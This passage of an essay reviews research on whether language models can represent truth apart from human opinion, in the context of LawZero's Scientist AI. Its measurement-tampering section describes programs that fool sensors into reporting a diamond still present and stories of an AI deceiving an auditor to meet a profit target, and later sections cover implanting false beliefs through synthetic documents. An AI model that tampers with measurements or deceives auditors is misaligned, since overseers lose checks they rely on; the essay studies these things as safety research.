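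In principle, only the exact posterior minimizes LawZero's training objective, so the objective is not indifferent. Theorem 5.2 would not apply to the network if a builder could compute this objective and training reached its minimum. The posterior itself could still be ambiguous if the records fit "experts would conclude X" and "X is true" equally well. The user would then see doubt instead of a confident error, as with the two readings of the Great Wall claim, unless the prior strongly favoured the wrong reading.

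### Measurements in place of human verdicts

The theorems still apply when an instrument replaces the human evaluator. Friedl and colleagues allow any evaluation mechanism, and state that their results also cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. In one of their examples, the anemometer that supplies a system's wind readings jams and always shows no wind. A capable system that learns about the fault stops relying on those readings, because the developers check its answers against another weather station. If the developers checked its answers against the jammed anemometer, the best-scoring answer would be "no wind".

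Suppose ice jams an anemometer on cold, wet days. The system receives temperature and humidity data, so these errors are learnable mistakes. By Theorem 5.1, a capable system trained to match the readings would report calm weather on icy days, even when its own model implied a strong wind. If no ice formed during training, Theorem 5.2 would leave open whether the system had learned to report the wind or the reading.

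A builder can avoid the false label by changing the wording of the record. "The air was calm at 9:00" is false when the anemometer has jammed, but "The anemometer showed no wind at 9:00" is true. The wind is then a latent variable, like the truth of a claim that a person asserts. Suppose there is wind on 80% of days, and the anemometer always shows no wind when the air is calm, whether or not it has jammed. If it jams on 90% of icy days, a reading of no wind lowers the probability of wind only from 0.80 to 0.78. If it jams on 1% of dry days, the same reading lowers it to 0.04.

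To make this calculation, the system needs an estimate of how often the instrument fails, just as it needs an estimate of how often a writer errs. It could learn the instrument's failure rate by comparing its readings with evidence that has independent errors, such as a second anemometer's readings or the height of waves on a nearby lake.

Instruments have an advantage over additional writers because their errors seldom follow popular opinion. An anemometer jams on icy days whether or not people expect wind. But popular opinion can still bias the results when people decide which readings to trust. Suppose an instrument is wrong 10% of the time, and a laboratory repeats a measurement only when the first result contradicts what everyone expects, then reports the second result. The laboratory will report a wrong result 1% of the time when the shared belief is right, but 19% of the time when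 it is wrong.

### Measurement tampering

Several instruments can also fail together, especially if someone tampers with them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four data sets to test whether a model can recognize this. Each has a trusted part, where all the measurements are correct, and an untrusted part, which includes some *fake positives*, cases where all the measurements indicate success although the attempt has failed.

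In one data set, short programs may remove a "diamond" from a simulated vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, a program removes the diamond but passes all three checks by leaving an equally hard rock and rewriting the code that reports the shine and the description. Another data set contains stories about an AI with a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and analyses the transactions, and in some stories the AI plans to deceive the auditor.

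Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements. They then tried to separate real successes from fake ones without using any correct labels from the untrusted part. In one method, they trained a probe to recognize cases where the measurements disagreed, then applied it to cases where they all agreed. This method worked best on the stories, though it did much worse than a probe trained on correct labels. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. In a third data set, the task was to judge whether a computer program was correct, with test results as the measurements. None of the new methods helped much on that task.

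Probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than chance, ranking fake successes above real ones more often than not. The trusted stories were simpler, and what indicated success in them tended to indicate fake success in the harder ones. This failure is more serious than the one in the example with 200 easy claims, where the estimate was too high but at least above one half.

These models were small, with at most seven billion weights, and Roger and colleagues created the tampering artificially. A Predictor would face ordinary faults more often than deliberate deception. Disagreement between instruments would help reveal such faults, unless a fault affected every instrument in the same way before anyone had seen it affect only some of them.

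### LawZero's reply

Bengio and colleagues respond that their design avoids part of the problem because its latent variables have names in ordinary language. They expect the network to apply the meanings it learns from measured claims to unmeasured ones.

But a human simulator can use ordinary words too. If people's conclusions and the measurements agree on every measured claim, both "The diamond is in the room" and "A careful viewer would conclude that the diamond is in the room" fit the network's training data.

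Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem "is not fully resolved". The network could contain information that none of its statements express and use it while producing coherent explanations. They argue that their safety guarantees don't require a full solution, again because they expect coordinated errors to be rare.

In the 2025 conference talk, Bengio made the stronger claim that, with enough data and computing power, people can trust the system when it confidently states that something is true, though it might withhold things it has worked out. Bengio reasoned that the system trains only on statements known for certain to be true or false, most of which follow from other statements by deduction. At worst, it would confirm only what a human could deduce. That is reassuring for mathematics, because valid deduction from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, but less so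 for the diamond, because a viewer judging from a video is not making a deduction and can be confident but wrong. Theorem 5.2 shows that perfect training labels alone would not prevent such errors.

When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said the latent variables' meanings might drift away from their wording, and suggested checking whether they still match how an ordinary language model would interpret that wording. This check could catch a variable whose meaning had become bizarre. It would be much less likely to catch one that had come to represent what informed people believe rather than what is true, because an ordinary language model learns the meanings of words from what people wrote.

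## What probes of language models find: truth or common opinion

Ordinary language models have no variable named "X is true". They train on text without source labels, and that training doesn't require them to judge which claims are correct. They therefore show what a model learns from predicting human text alone. If they form a truth variable anyway, the Predictor should learn one more easily. If they form a record of common opinion instead, the Predictor's training will have to overcome that tendency.

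Researchers look for such a variable with a probe, a small classifier like the one in contrast-consistent search, but they usually train it on correct labels. They give the model statements marked true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations at the end of each one. Llama 3.1 8B, a model often used for this, has 4,096 activations there in each of its 32 layers. The probe learns one weight per activation and returns

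P(true) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−w·h</sup>),

where h is the list of activations with their averages subtracted, w is the list of weights, and w·h is the sum of the products. With two activations of 1.5 and 1, and weights of 2 and −1, w·h is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The weights define a *truth direction*, along which the probability rises.

Most studies report a score called AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

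### Topic, negation and difficulty

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported truth directions that carried over from one topic to another. A probe trained on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording could explain this and found that a classifier given only the words was right 49% of the time, about chance. But a probe trained on "larger than" statements correctly classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements in a model with 13 billion weights, and 55% in one with 70 billion. A rule like "the first number is the larger one" would get every "larger than" statement right and every "smaller than" statement wrong.

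Negation caused similar failures. Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained them in 2024 with two directions in the model's activations, one that follows truth in every sentence and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". Suppose a probe adds the two, and a true affirmative sentence scores 1 on the first and 2 on the second, for a total of 3. A true negated sentence then scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the probe classifies it as false.

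Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the result depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements about the locations of cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but it scored about 0 on their negated versions between layers 4 and 10. It handled both kinds well in the middle layers, where the direction that ignores negation had become the stronger of the two directions. Bürger and colleagues had examined layer 12, where the two directions were about equally strong.

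Difficulty was a bigger obstacle. For instance, Poulis and colleagues tested statements that exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82 on them, but one trained on the two-city version scored only 0.57 on the same five-city statements. Probes for arithmetic also did much worse when a sum needed two or three operations. We would expect this if the direction mainly reflects whether a statement matches text the model has memorized, but it could also mean that small models are poor at counting. Either way, a probe that works on memorized facts may not work on claims whose truth the model has to infer from scattered evidence, which is where a separate truth variable would be most useful.

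### Kinds of truth and the wishes of a listener

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. That is good evidence of a general feature, but the feature is not T as defined here, because the data count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true when it is true only in the story. A Predictor that used this feature would make the same mistake that the copying network made about Narnia.

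The same probes scored only about 0.55 on answers the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that test, Ying and colleagues counted a false statement as the honest one, because it was what the user had asked for. A probe should therefore have scored near 0 if it followed literal truth and near 1 if it followed the user's expectation, but these probes did neither consistently.

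A probe trained on all the data sets together worked on all of them, so a more general direction exists, but the model may not use it. In a smaller Llama model, pushing the activations along most of the specialized directions slightly favoured correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction had the opposite effect.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad are more sceptical in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). Across 16 models, they found that common probing methods gave no reliable direction that transferred. They also found a third signal for statements that are neither true nor false, which a probe with two labels cannot indicate.

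### Grammar that looks like belief

A change in the wording of a prompt can easily look like a change in what a model believes. In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words a model is disposed to produce. At each layer of Qwen3.5-4B, they added up the probabilities of supporting words like "correct", refuting words like "myth" and hedging words like "unclear".

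Their first experiment seemed to show three things. When a strong source asserted a fact and a weaker one denied it, refuting words became at least 2,000 times more probable than in plain factual sentences. When users said they believed a common myth, hedging words were prominent. The model also seemed to form a verdict and then suppress it before answering.

They then repeated the tests with the grammar held constant. Even when the two sources agreed, refuting words were at least 250 times more probable than after plain sentences, because a prompt ending "Therefore, the claim that X is" is likely to continue with a word like "true" or "false". The model hedged as much about true beliefs as about myths. When allowed to continue, it wrote out a verdict in 17 of 20 cases, so it hadn't suppressed its verdict.

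The ratio of refuting to supporting words passed the check. At layer 24, refuting words were typically 26 times as probable as supporting ones when the sources conflicted, and supporting words were 43 times as probable as refuting ones when they agreed. The claims were true in both versions, but the last source denied them in one, and the model often called a true claim false when it did. The most robust signal in this study therefore tracked what the sources said, much as a copying network would.

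The ratio also favored refutation more strongly for myths than for true beliefs, by a factor of 4 to 10. This suggests the model retained some information about which beliefs were false, although the study covered only one small model and 20 examples of each kind.

### How a truth direction can form

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models can learn a truth direction without truth labels because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so recognizing that the first claim is false helps a model predict the second.

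They tested this with small transformers trained on pairs of facts, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with their nationality. Both facts in a pair were correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both had random answers. Knowing which kind of pair it is saves up to

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting the second answer. The saving is 1 bit if half the pairs are correct and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

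A truth direction formed even when 99% of the pairs were correct. The network memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and the direction appeared at about step 7,500. By then, the network was comparing the answer in the text with the one it had memorized. When the two matched, they partly cancelled, leaving activations that were smaller overall than after a mismatch. A later step rescaled the activations to the same overall size, which made the network more confident about its next answer after a match and less confident after a mismatch. When all the pairs were correct, no truth direction formed in the fully trained networks.

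Llama 3 8B's behavior fits this account. The correct answer to a question was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled "certain-false" appeared together in news articles about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, not false statements by its author.

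The "truth" in this mechanism is the answer the network has memorized, which is the one that appears most often in its training text. Suppose 80 of 100 pages state that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The network would memorize "visible", so a page with the correct answer would produce a mismatch, and the truth direction would mark that answer as false.

#### Reliable and unreliable authors

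Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, offer a related explanation. No author is right about everything, but reliable authors may resemble one another, for example by writing formally and accepting the same well-known facts. A model could group them into a type, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona, and use that type to predict what such an author would write about a new subject.

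Researchers fine-tuned the language model Alpaca on correct answers to part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On unrelated questions from the same test, the share of answers that human judges rated truthful rose from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers lowered it to 7%. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model answer questions about the climate, so the training probably changed which type of author the model imitated. Part of the gain may simply have come from learning to answer "no" more often, since that is often the right answer in TruthfulQA.

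An experiment with artificial arithmetic tested whether authors have to fall into truthful and untruthful types. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, and each equation named the agent that wrote it. In one version, some agents were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. In the other, each agent was right about different operators. Probes better predicted whether the network would answer correctly in the first version. In the second, the network gave false answers on a new operator even for the most truthful agent, because it answered like whichever agent had most often agreed with the truthful one.

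A model that has learned types of author can discount a hundred pages written by cranks instead of just counting assertions. But it can't detect an error that the reliable authors share. In 1980, for example, authors who were formal, careful and right about most of medicine wrongly blamed acid for ulcers. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts accept, so such a model would be tracking truth by their definition, but only well-informed belief by the one used here.

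### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Researchers can more easily test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's own answers, because they can train a model to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model answered correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and made a systematic error if it contained Bob. On addition problems, for instance, a model prompted with Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

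The probes were trained on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer were the same, so they could have learned either one. They were then applied to Bob's prompts, where the two differed. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answer while the model gave Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe closed. The floor was the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling was the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method closed 89% of the gap, and 75% when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to a score of about 0.79. Contrast-consistent search closed 54%.

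This is strong evidence that a model's activations can keep the right answer separate from what a named speaker would say. But the models had learned most of the right answers from ordinary text before Bob appeared in their training, and they still had to give those answers when the prompt named Alice. If the original training text had contained Bob's errors, Alice's answers would presumably have contained them too, and the probe would have had no correct answer to find.

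### False claims that many people believe

Popular misconceptions are a harder test, because the training text contains the error many times. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models and found that probes detected wrong answers about misconceptions far better than the models' stated confidence did. On standard questions, the two methods were about equally good. The models' activations therefore contained information about the misconceptions that their outputs didn't show. People have corrected these misconceptions in the past, so the information could have come from the corrections.

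At least four of the studies above, those by Poulis and colleagues, Ying and colleagues, Ravfogel and colleagues, and Mallen and colleagues, included no set of popular misconceptions. The truth, popular opinion and expert opinion all agree on where Paris is, so a probe that tracked any one of them could score perfectly on claims like that. None of the studies in this section tests a claim on which today's experts are wrong, because nobody could have labelled it correctly.

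Even if every label is correct, a probe might learn the wrong direction. Suppose a model's activations contain a noisy truth direction that classifies 95% of claims correctly and a clear direction for expert opinion that classifies 98% correctly. On 1,000 correctly labelled claims, the truth direction would make 50 errors and the opinion direction 20, so a probe trained to minimize errors would learn the opinion direction.

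#### Beliefs from the past

Researchers can work around the missing labels by using claims that informed people once believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, made models imitate 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin. They compared false statements the character would have believed, like "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

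Before any role-play, one probe was trained to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate falsehoods that people of the time believed from those they rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular, so the truth direction was not simply measuring whether people had once believed a claim. This is encouraging, but a probe for present-day expert opinion would give the same result, because modern textbooks also reject old beliefs such as the aether.

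Fine-tuning the model to play a character hardly changed this, even though the model then identified itself as the character 98% of the time. The table shows how far false statements moved on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. It also shows how often the model defended such statements when challenged.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged |
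|---|---|---|
| Playing a historical character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful training, such as bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row gives the shift for a different set of statements: those that deny or excuse historical atrocities, which the training had not mentioned. The facts about those atrocities hadn't changed, so the probe was measuring something that training can alter without new evidence. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) similarly argues that truth probes may measure what a model believes, which can differ from what is correct.

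#### When the training text is wrong

The most direct test is to change what the text asserts and see whether the truth direction follows. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, wrote four sets of more than 12,000 artificial documents about why people use AI chatbots and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-32B on each set. In one set, most users want to help others; in another, most want to exploit them; and in the other two, the main motives are self-advancement and simply finishing the task.

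They had already trained a truth probe on the original model, using only statements about cities and Spanish translations. When they applied it to the four copies, it rated each copy's own account of users as truer than the other three, and the result held when they negated the claims. The four accounts name different main motives, so at most one can be right. In each copy, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities had followed whatever the documents asserted.

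*Believe It or Not* found that models can hold an implanted falsehood much as they hold real knowledge, but that the belief is fragile if it contradicts basic facts about the world. This supports LawZero's expectation that false claims will conflict with other records. But claims about the motives of chatbot users conflict with very little else that a model has read, and the same is true of many disputed claims for which testimony is the only evidence.

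### What a positive result would mean for the Predictor

So far, these experiments give good evidence against simple copying but little against belief-tracking. A stronger result would need a model whose training text contains an expert error that nobody had yet corrected. Suppose a model trained only on text up to 1980 rated the bacterial explanation of ulcers as truer than the acid one, and also rated the correct view above many other errors of that period. That would show that predicting text can produce a variable that departs from informed opinion toward the truth.

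Finding a truth variable with a probe would not show that the Predictor's answers come from that variable. A probe finds its direction using labels, and the Predictor would have none for claims it knows only from testimony. In the quirky models, the activations contained the correct answer while the output followed Bob. A Predictor could likewise contain a good truth variable and still base its answer to "X is true" on a variable for what experts believe.

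A negative result in ordinary language models wouldn't rule out success for the Predictor either. An ordinary language model gains little from representing truth separately, and its training text doesn't mark which sentences are measurements. The Predictor's training data would mark them, and it would also have a separate variable for each asserted claim and a different training objective. Any of these differences might help.

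Probes could still help check a Predictor once one exists. A builder could train a probe on claims that people have checked by measurement, apply it to other claims, and investigate where it disagrees with the Predictor's own answer. Agreement would be less informative, because both could reflect expert opinion.

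## Whether labelling the source stops a model from absorbing the claim

Contextualized data would supply the source labels that most models in the probing studies never had. These labels help only if a model understands that "a magazine said that celery causes migraine" leaves open whether celery does, and if training on that sentence doesn't simply make "celery causes migraine" more probable to the model. Existing models can often understand such a sentence correctly and still absorb the claim when trained on it.

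### Learning which source to trust

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model can learn to absorb more from one source than from another. The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training texts were definitions stating whom an alias stood for, and others were questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living.

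Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second string might identify "abc" as Socrates when the answers described somebody who had lived in the UK.

A model with 2.8 billion weights was trained first on this material, then on definitions of new aliases, with the same two strings but no questions or answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable string. The strings meant nothing at the start, so the model had learned from the first stage how much to absorb from each source.

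The model predicted both kinds of definition equally well, so it could reproduce what both sources had said without relying on them equally elsewhere. Contextualized data are meant to achieve this. But the effect was small. In the first stage, the model absorbed some of the unreliable definitions even though this made its answers slightly worse. On one test, it also absorbed definitions better when they came with a string it had never seen than when they came with the reliable string, which the researchers couldn't explain.

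"Reliable" here meant only that a source agreed with the other training text. If medical textbooks from 1980 had supplied the questions and answers, a source that attributed ulcers to a bacterium would have counted as unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to treat common misunderstandings as reliable. Once a source has a good record, the model also absorbs its errors more readily. When the strings were right about reliability 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than it absorbed true ones from the unreliable source.

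### Documents that announce they are false

A stronger label states outright that the text is false. *Believe It or Not* tested such labels on 24 invented facts, ranging from plausible news to a new law of gravity. For each fact, the researchers generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. They then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document. A short warning said that the text was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer one also listed which parts were false.

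The warnings weakened the model's belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. The model readily identified the documents as false when asked, so it had interpreted the warnings correctly. Another warning, which introduced the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

The researchers also rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model absorbed the claims equally in each case. This test is closer to what contextualized data would do, because a source label doesn't indicate whether a claim is false. But the result is weaker evidence of a fault, since 40,000 documents that agree might persuade even a careful reader.

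Labelling did work when the researchers put the false facts into conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the facts were true. After training on these conversations, the model did not believe the facts when the instruction was absent. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but didn't reliably prevent it. The researchers suggest that the instruction led the model to play a role, so training changed the role but not its normal answers.

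Other evidence suggests that plain denial is a weak label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on statements that an alias "is" or "is not" a certain person. The model was better at naming the person after "is" than after "is not", but no better at answering questions about attributes such as the person's country. In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gabeorosan found that a flat statement that a document was false had little effect on models' belief in the claim. Naming a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who rejected the claim, lowered belief significantly. Such framings are common in ordinary text, so a model may already have learned what usually follows from them.

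### Why a warning can leak

We can see how a model might understand a warning and still absorb the claim by reducing it to two numbers. Let u be the model's general tendency to state the claim and v the extra tendency when the warning is present. The model states the claim with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(u + vw)</sup>),

where w is 1 with the warning and 0 without it. Suppose u starts at −8 for an absurd claim, a probability of 0.0003, and at −1 for a plausible one, a probability of 0.27. In both cases v starts at 0.

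Every training document has the warning and states the claim, so training has to raise the sum u + v. Suppose training stops when the sum reaches 4, which is a probability of 0.98. Both u and v affect the prediction equally, so each training step changes them by the same amount, and each rises by half of the total increase. For the absurd claim, u rises from −8 to −2, and the model's probability without the warning is 0.12. For the plausible claim, u rises from −1 to 1.5, and the probability is 0.82. If the training documents had no warnings, u alone would have risen to 4 in both cases.

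A real network has billions of weights, so this is only a rough picture. But it reproduces the pattern in the experiment, where the warnings mattered much more for absurd facts. It also suggests that adding training texts that deny the claim and carry no warning would help, because they push u back down and v then has to account for the difference.

The standard training recipe in *Believe It or Not* put a short marker before every document that taught a false fact, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. This made the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations, but it still believed the fact when asked about it.

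### Teaching a model what a label means

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used labels for the opposite purpose, to try to make a model believe whatever appeared in a special "facts" field of its prompt. They generated about ten thousand false facts and several hundred documents for each, and put the relevant fact in the field before every document. They also included ordinary requests with the field missing, empty or filled with something irrelevant, and trained the model to answer these as it had before.

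They then put new false facts in the field and counted how often the model used them as its own knowledge, without mentioning their source. The original model, Qwen3-8B, did so in 9% of answers to simple questions. When its answer relied on a false fact, it nearly always attributed the fact to the prompt. After training on 100 facts, the rate on new facts was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%.

The model at first treated the field as a source that had said something. It learned in training to treat the field as a source of truth, because the documents that followed it were always written as if the fact were true. The effect of a label like "S said" would likewise depend on the text that accompanies it in training, whatever its ordinary meaning.

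The method did less damage to the model's other beliefs than implanting facts one at a time. The trained model remained nearly as good as the original at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts. That test doesn't cover the ten thousand false facts, so it is only indirect evidence that they stayed tied to the field. The training also had some effect outside the field. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, described earlier, to look for words like "false" and "wrong" in the models' activations. When a prompt contained a false statement outside the field, these words were weaker in the trained models than in the original.

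### Web addresses in pretraining

Those experiments introduced labels only after the models had trained on a large part of the Internet. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao et al., 2025) used them from the start. It placed each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training and left the addresses out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way performed as well on standard tests as one trained without the addresses, using a third less data.

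Scrambled addresses, which showed only that two documents came from the same site, worked about as well as real ones, so the benefit seems to come mainly from grouping documents by source. Grouping is useful for a system that has to learn how often each source errs, but the tests measured general ability, not whether the model discounted false claims from poor sites.

Gao and colleagues could also steer the trained model by starting a prompt with a web address. Wikipedia's address made harmful text less likely, and the address of an invented quiz site improved answers to common-knowledge questions. In both cases the model predicted what such a site would publish. It had learned more about the assertion variable A, which doesn't by itself give it a separate estimate of the truth variable T.

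Quality labels can affect what a model remembers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li put a fixed string before useful documents and found that the model was better at answering questions about them. Whether a document counted as useful depended on how often the training data covered its subject, so a popular misconception would easily qualify.

### What finished models do with a named source

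Tests of finished models show how well they understand the wording of a contextualized record. Suzgun and colleagues (2025), who extended the work in *Belief in the Machine* to 24 models, found that newer models answered correctly about 95% of the time when asked about a third person's false belief, but only about 63% of the time when the false belief was the user's own. A contextualized record is always about a third person, so it has the form that models handle better.

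*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on false statements in 19 kinds of wording. A model counted as persuaded if it then accepted the false answer and rejected the true one. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the least persuasive kinds. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority such as "According to the World Factbook" were among the most persuasive. The models therefore responded differently to two kinds of attribution, which is reasonable if they were judging the sources.

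Other experiments suggest that models judge sources poorly. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a news site had given a different figure and measured how far its answer moved. They used 132 sites with reliability ratings and ran nearly 670,000 trials. How far the answers moved had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Larger and newer models did no better on reliability, though the newest in the study was GPT-5, from 2025.

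The models' answers did not fully reflect the information they had about the sites. Their reliability ratings correlated with established ratings at 0.41. When the models had to rate a site before answering, the size of the change correlated with their rating at 0.46. Asking for the rating therefore helped, but the change still followed it only loosely.

For multiple-choice questions, we can calculate how far an answer should move. Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its endorsement multiplies the odds of an answer by

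3r / (1 − r).

On a four-option question, a source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its endorsement should not change the odds of an answer. If the source is right 5% of the time, its endorsement should multiply those odds by 0.16, which makes it strong evidence against the answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told two small reasoning models how accurate a source was and measured how much its endorsement changed the odds they gave an answer. Both models moved towards the endorsed answer at every stated accuracy, even 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should make the multiplier 361 times as large, but it became only about 4.3 times as large in one model and 1.5 times in the other.

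The same models gave an answer a higher probability when its source was "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The average effect would raise a probability from 0.25 to 0.34. They gave an answer a lower probability when a professor said it was wrong, so they could process simple negation. These models have only two to four billion weights, either in total or in use at a time, and larger ones may do better. *The SMeL Test* (2025) included larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It instructed them to ignore an unreliable source when summarizing two documents, and none kept that source out of its summaries completely.

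#### Inferring what a speaker believes

A system that explains assertions also has to track what speakers know. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open models stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is either watching or away. Only 14 reliably took into account whether the owner had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and larger models generally did better. The test used the probabilities the models gave to the next word, with no chance to reason first.

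Zheng and colleagues, whose experiments with "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" came up earlier, found a less obvious problem. They asked models what a speaker in a given state of mind would say, and separately what state of mind a speaker must be in to say a given sentence. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. The models answered that a speaker who had evidence of rain but believed it was dry would say only that it wasn't raining. But they also answered that this speaker might say the paradoxical sentence. Letting the models reason made such inconsistencies more common.

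Bayes' rule connects these two judgements in the Predictor, as it does in the celery arithmetic. A model that makes both judgements from remembered rules could sound sensible about each and still draw the wrong conclusion from a record.

### Separating the labels from the objective

These results suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data may not produce an honest system. In ordinary training, a label limits what a model absorbs only if other text gives the model reason to discount the claim. The results are weaker evidence about the full Scientist AI design, which also changes the training objective. That objective would penalize assigning a high probability to "X is true" whenever the exact posterior was low, however often people had said X.

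The labels would also have more support in that design, because the data would include measurements stated as facts, without a speaker, and some of these would contradict what people say. In the two-number example, they would push u back down, as the texts without a warning do. A claim known only from testimony has no such measurements, so the objective or what the network learned on other subjects would have to keep the model from absorbing it.

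An experiment could test the labels and the objective separately. A builder would invent several thousand claims about made-up minerals, half of them true, so that no network could know the answers beforehand. One source would report on half the claims with 90% accuracy, and another would report on the rest with 60% accuracy. The builder would then train four networks of equal size from scratch. All four would see the reports, along with measurements for a tenth of the claims.

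| How the records present a report | What training scores | Correct answer if the 90% source asserts a claim | Correct answer if the 60% source does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | Predicted text | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "S said" and the claim | Predicted text | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The claim alone | Predicted text, and truth in simulated worlds | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "S said" and the claim | Predicted text, and truth in simulated worlds | 0.90 | 0.60 |

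The simulated worlds would follow the same rules but contain different claims, and the builder would know which claims were true. All four networks would read the text from these worlds, but only the last two would be trained to predict whether the claims were true. The correct answers apply to claims without a measurement. Without source names, an asserted claim is equally likely to have come from either source, so the best answer is the average, 0.75.

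A network that absorbs every claim in its training text would output close to 1 in every case. If the second network did this and the fourth gave the correct values of 0.90 and 0.60, the labels would be useful only with the new objective. If the second network also gave the correct values, labels and a few measurements would be enough, and a builder could keep ordinary training. The builder could then repeat the experiment without any measurements for one group of minerals, to test whether a network that had learned to discount the weaker source on other minerals would also do so for claims that appeared only in testimony.
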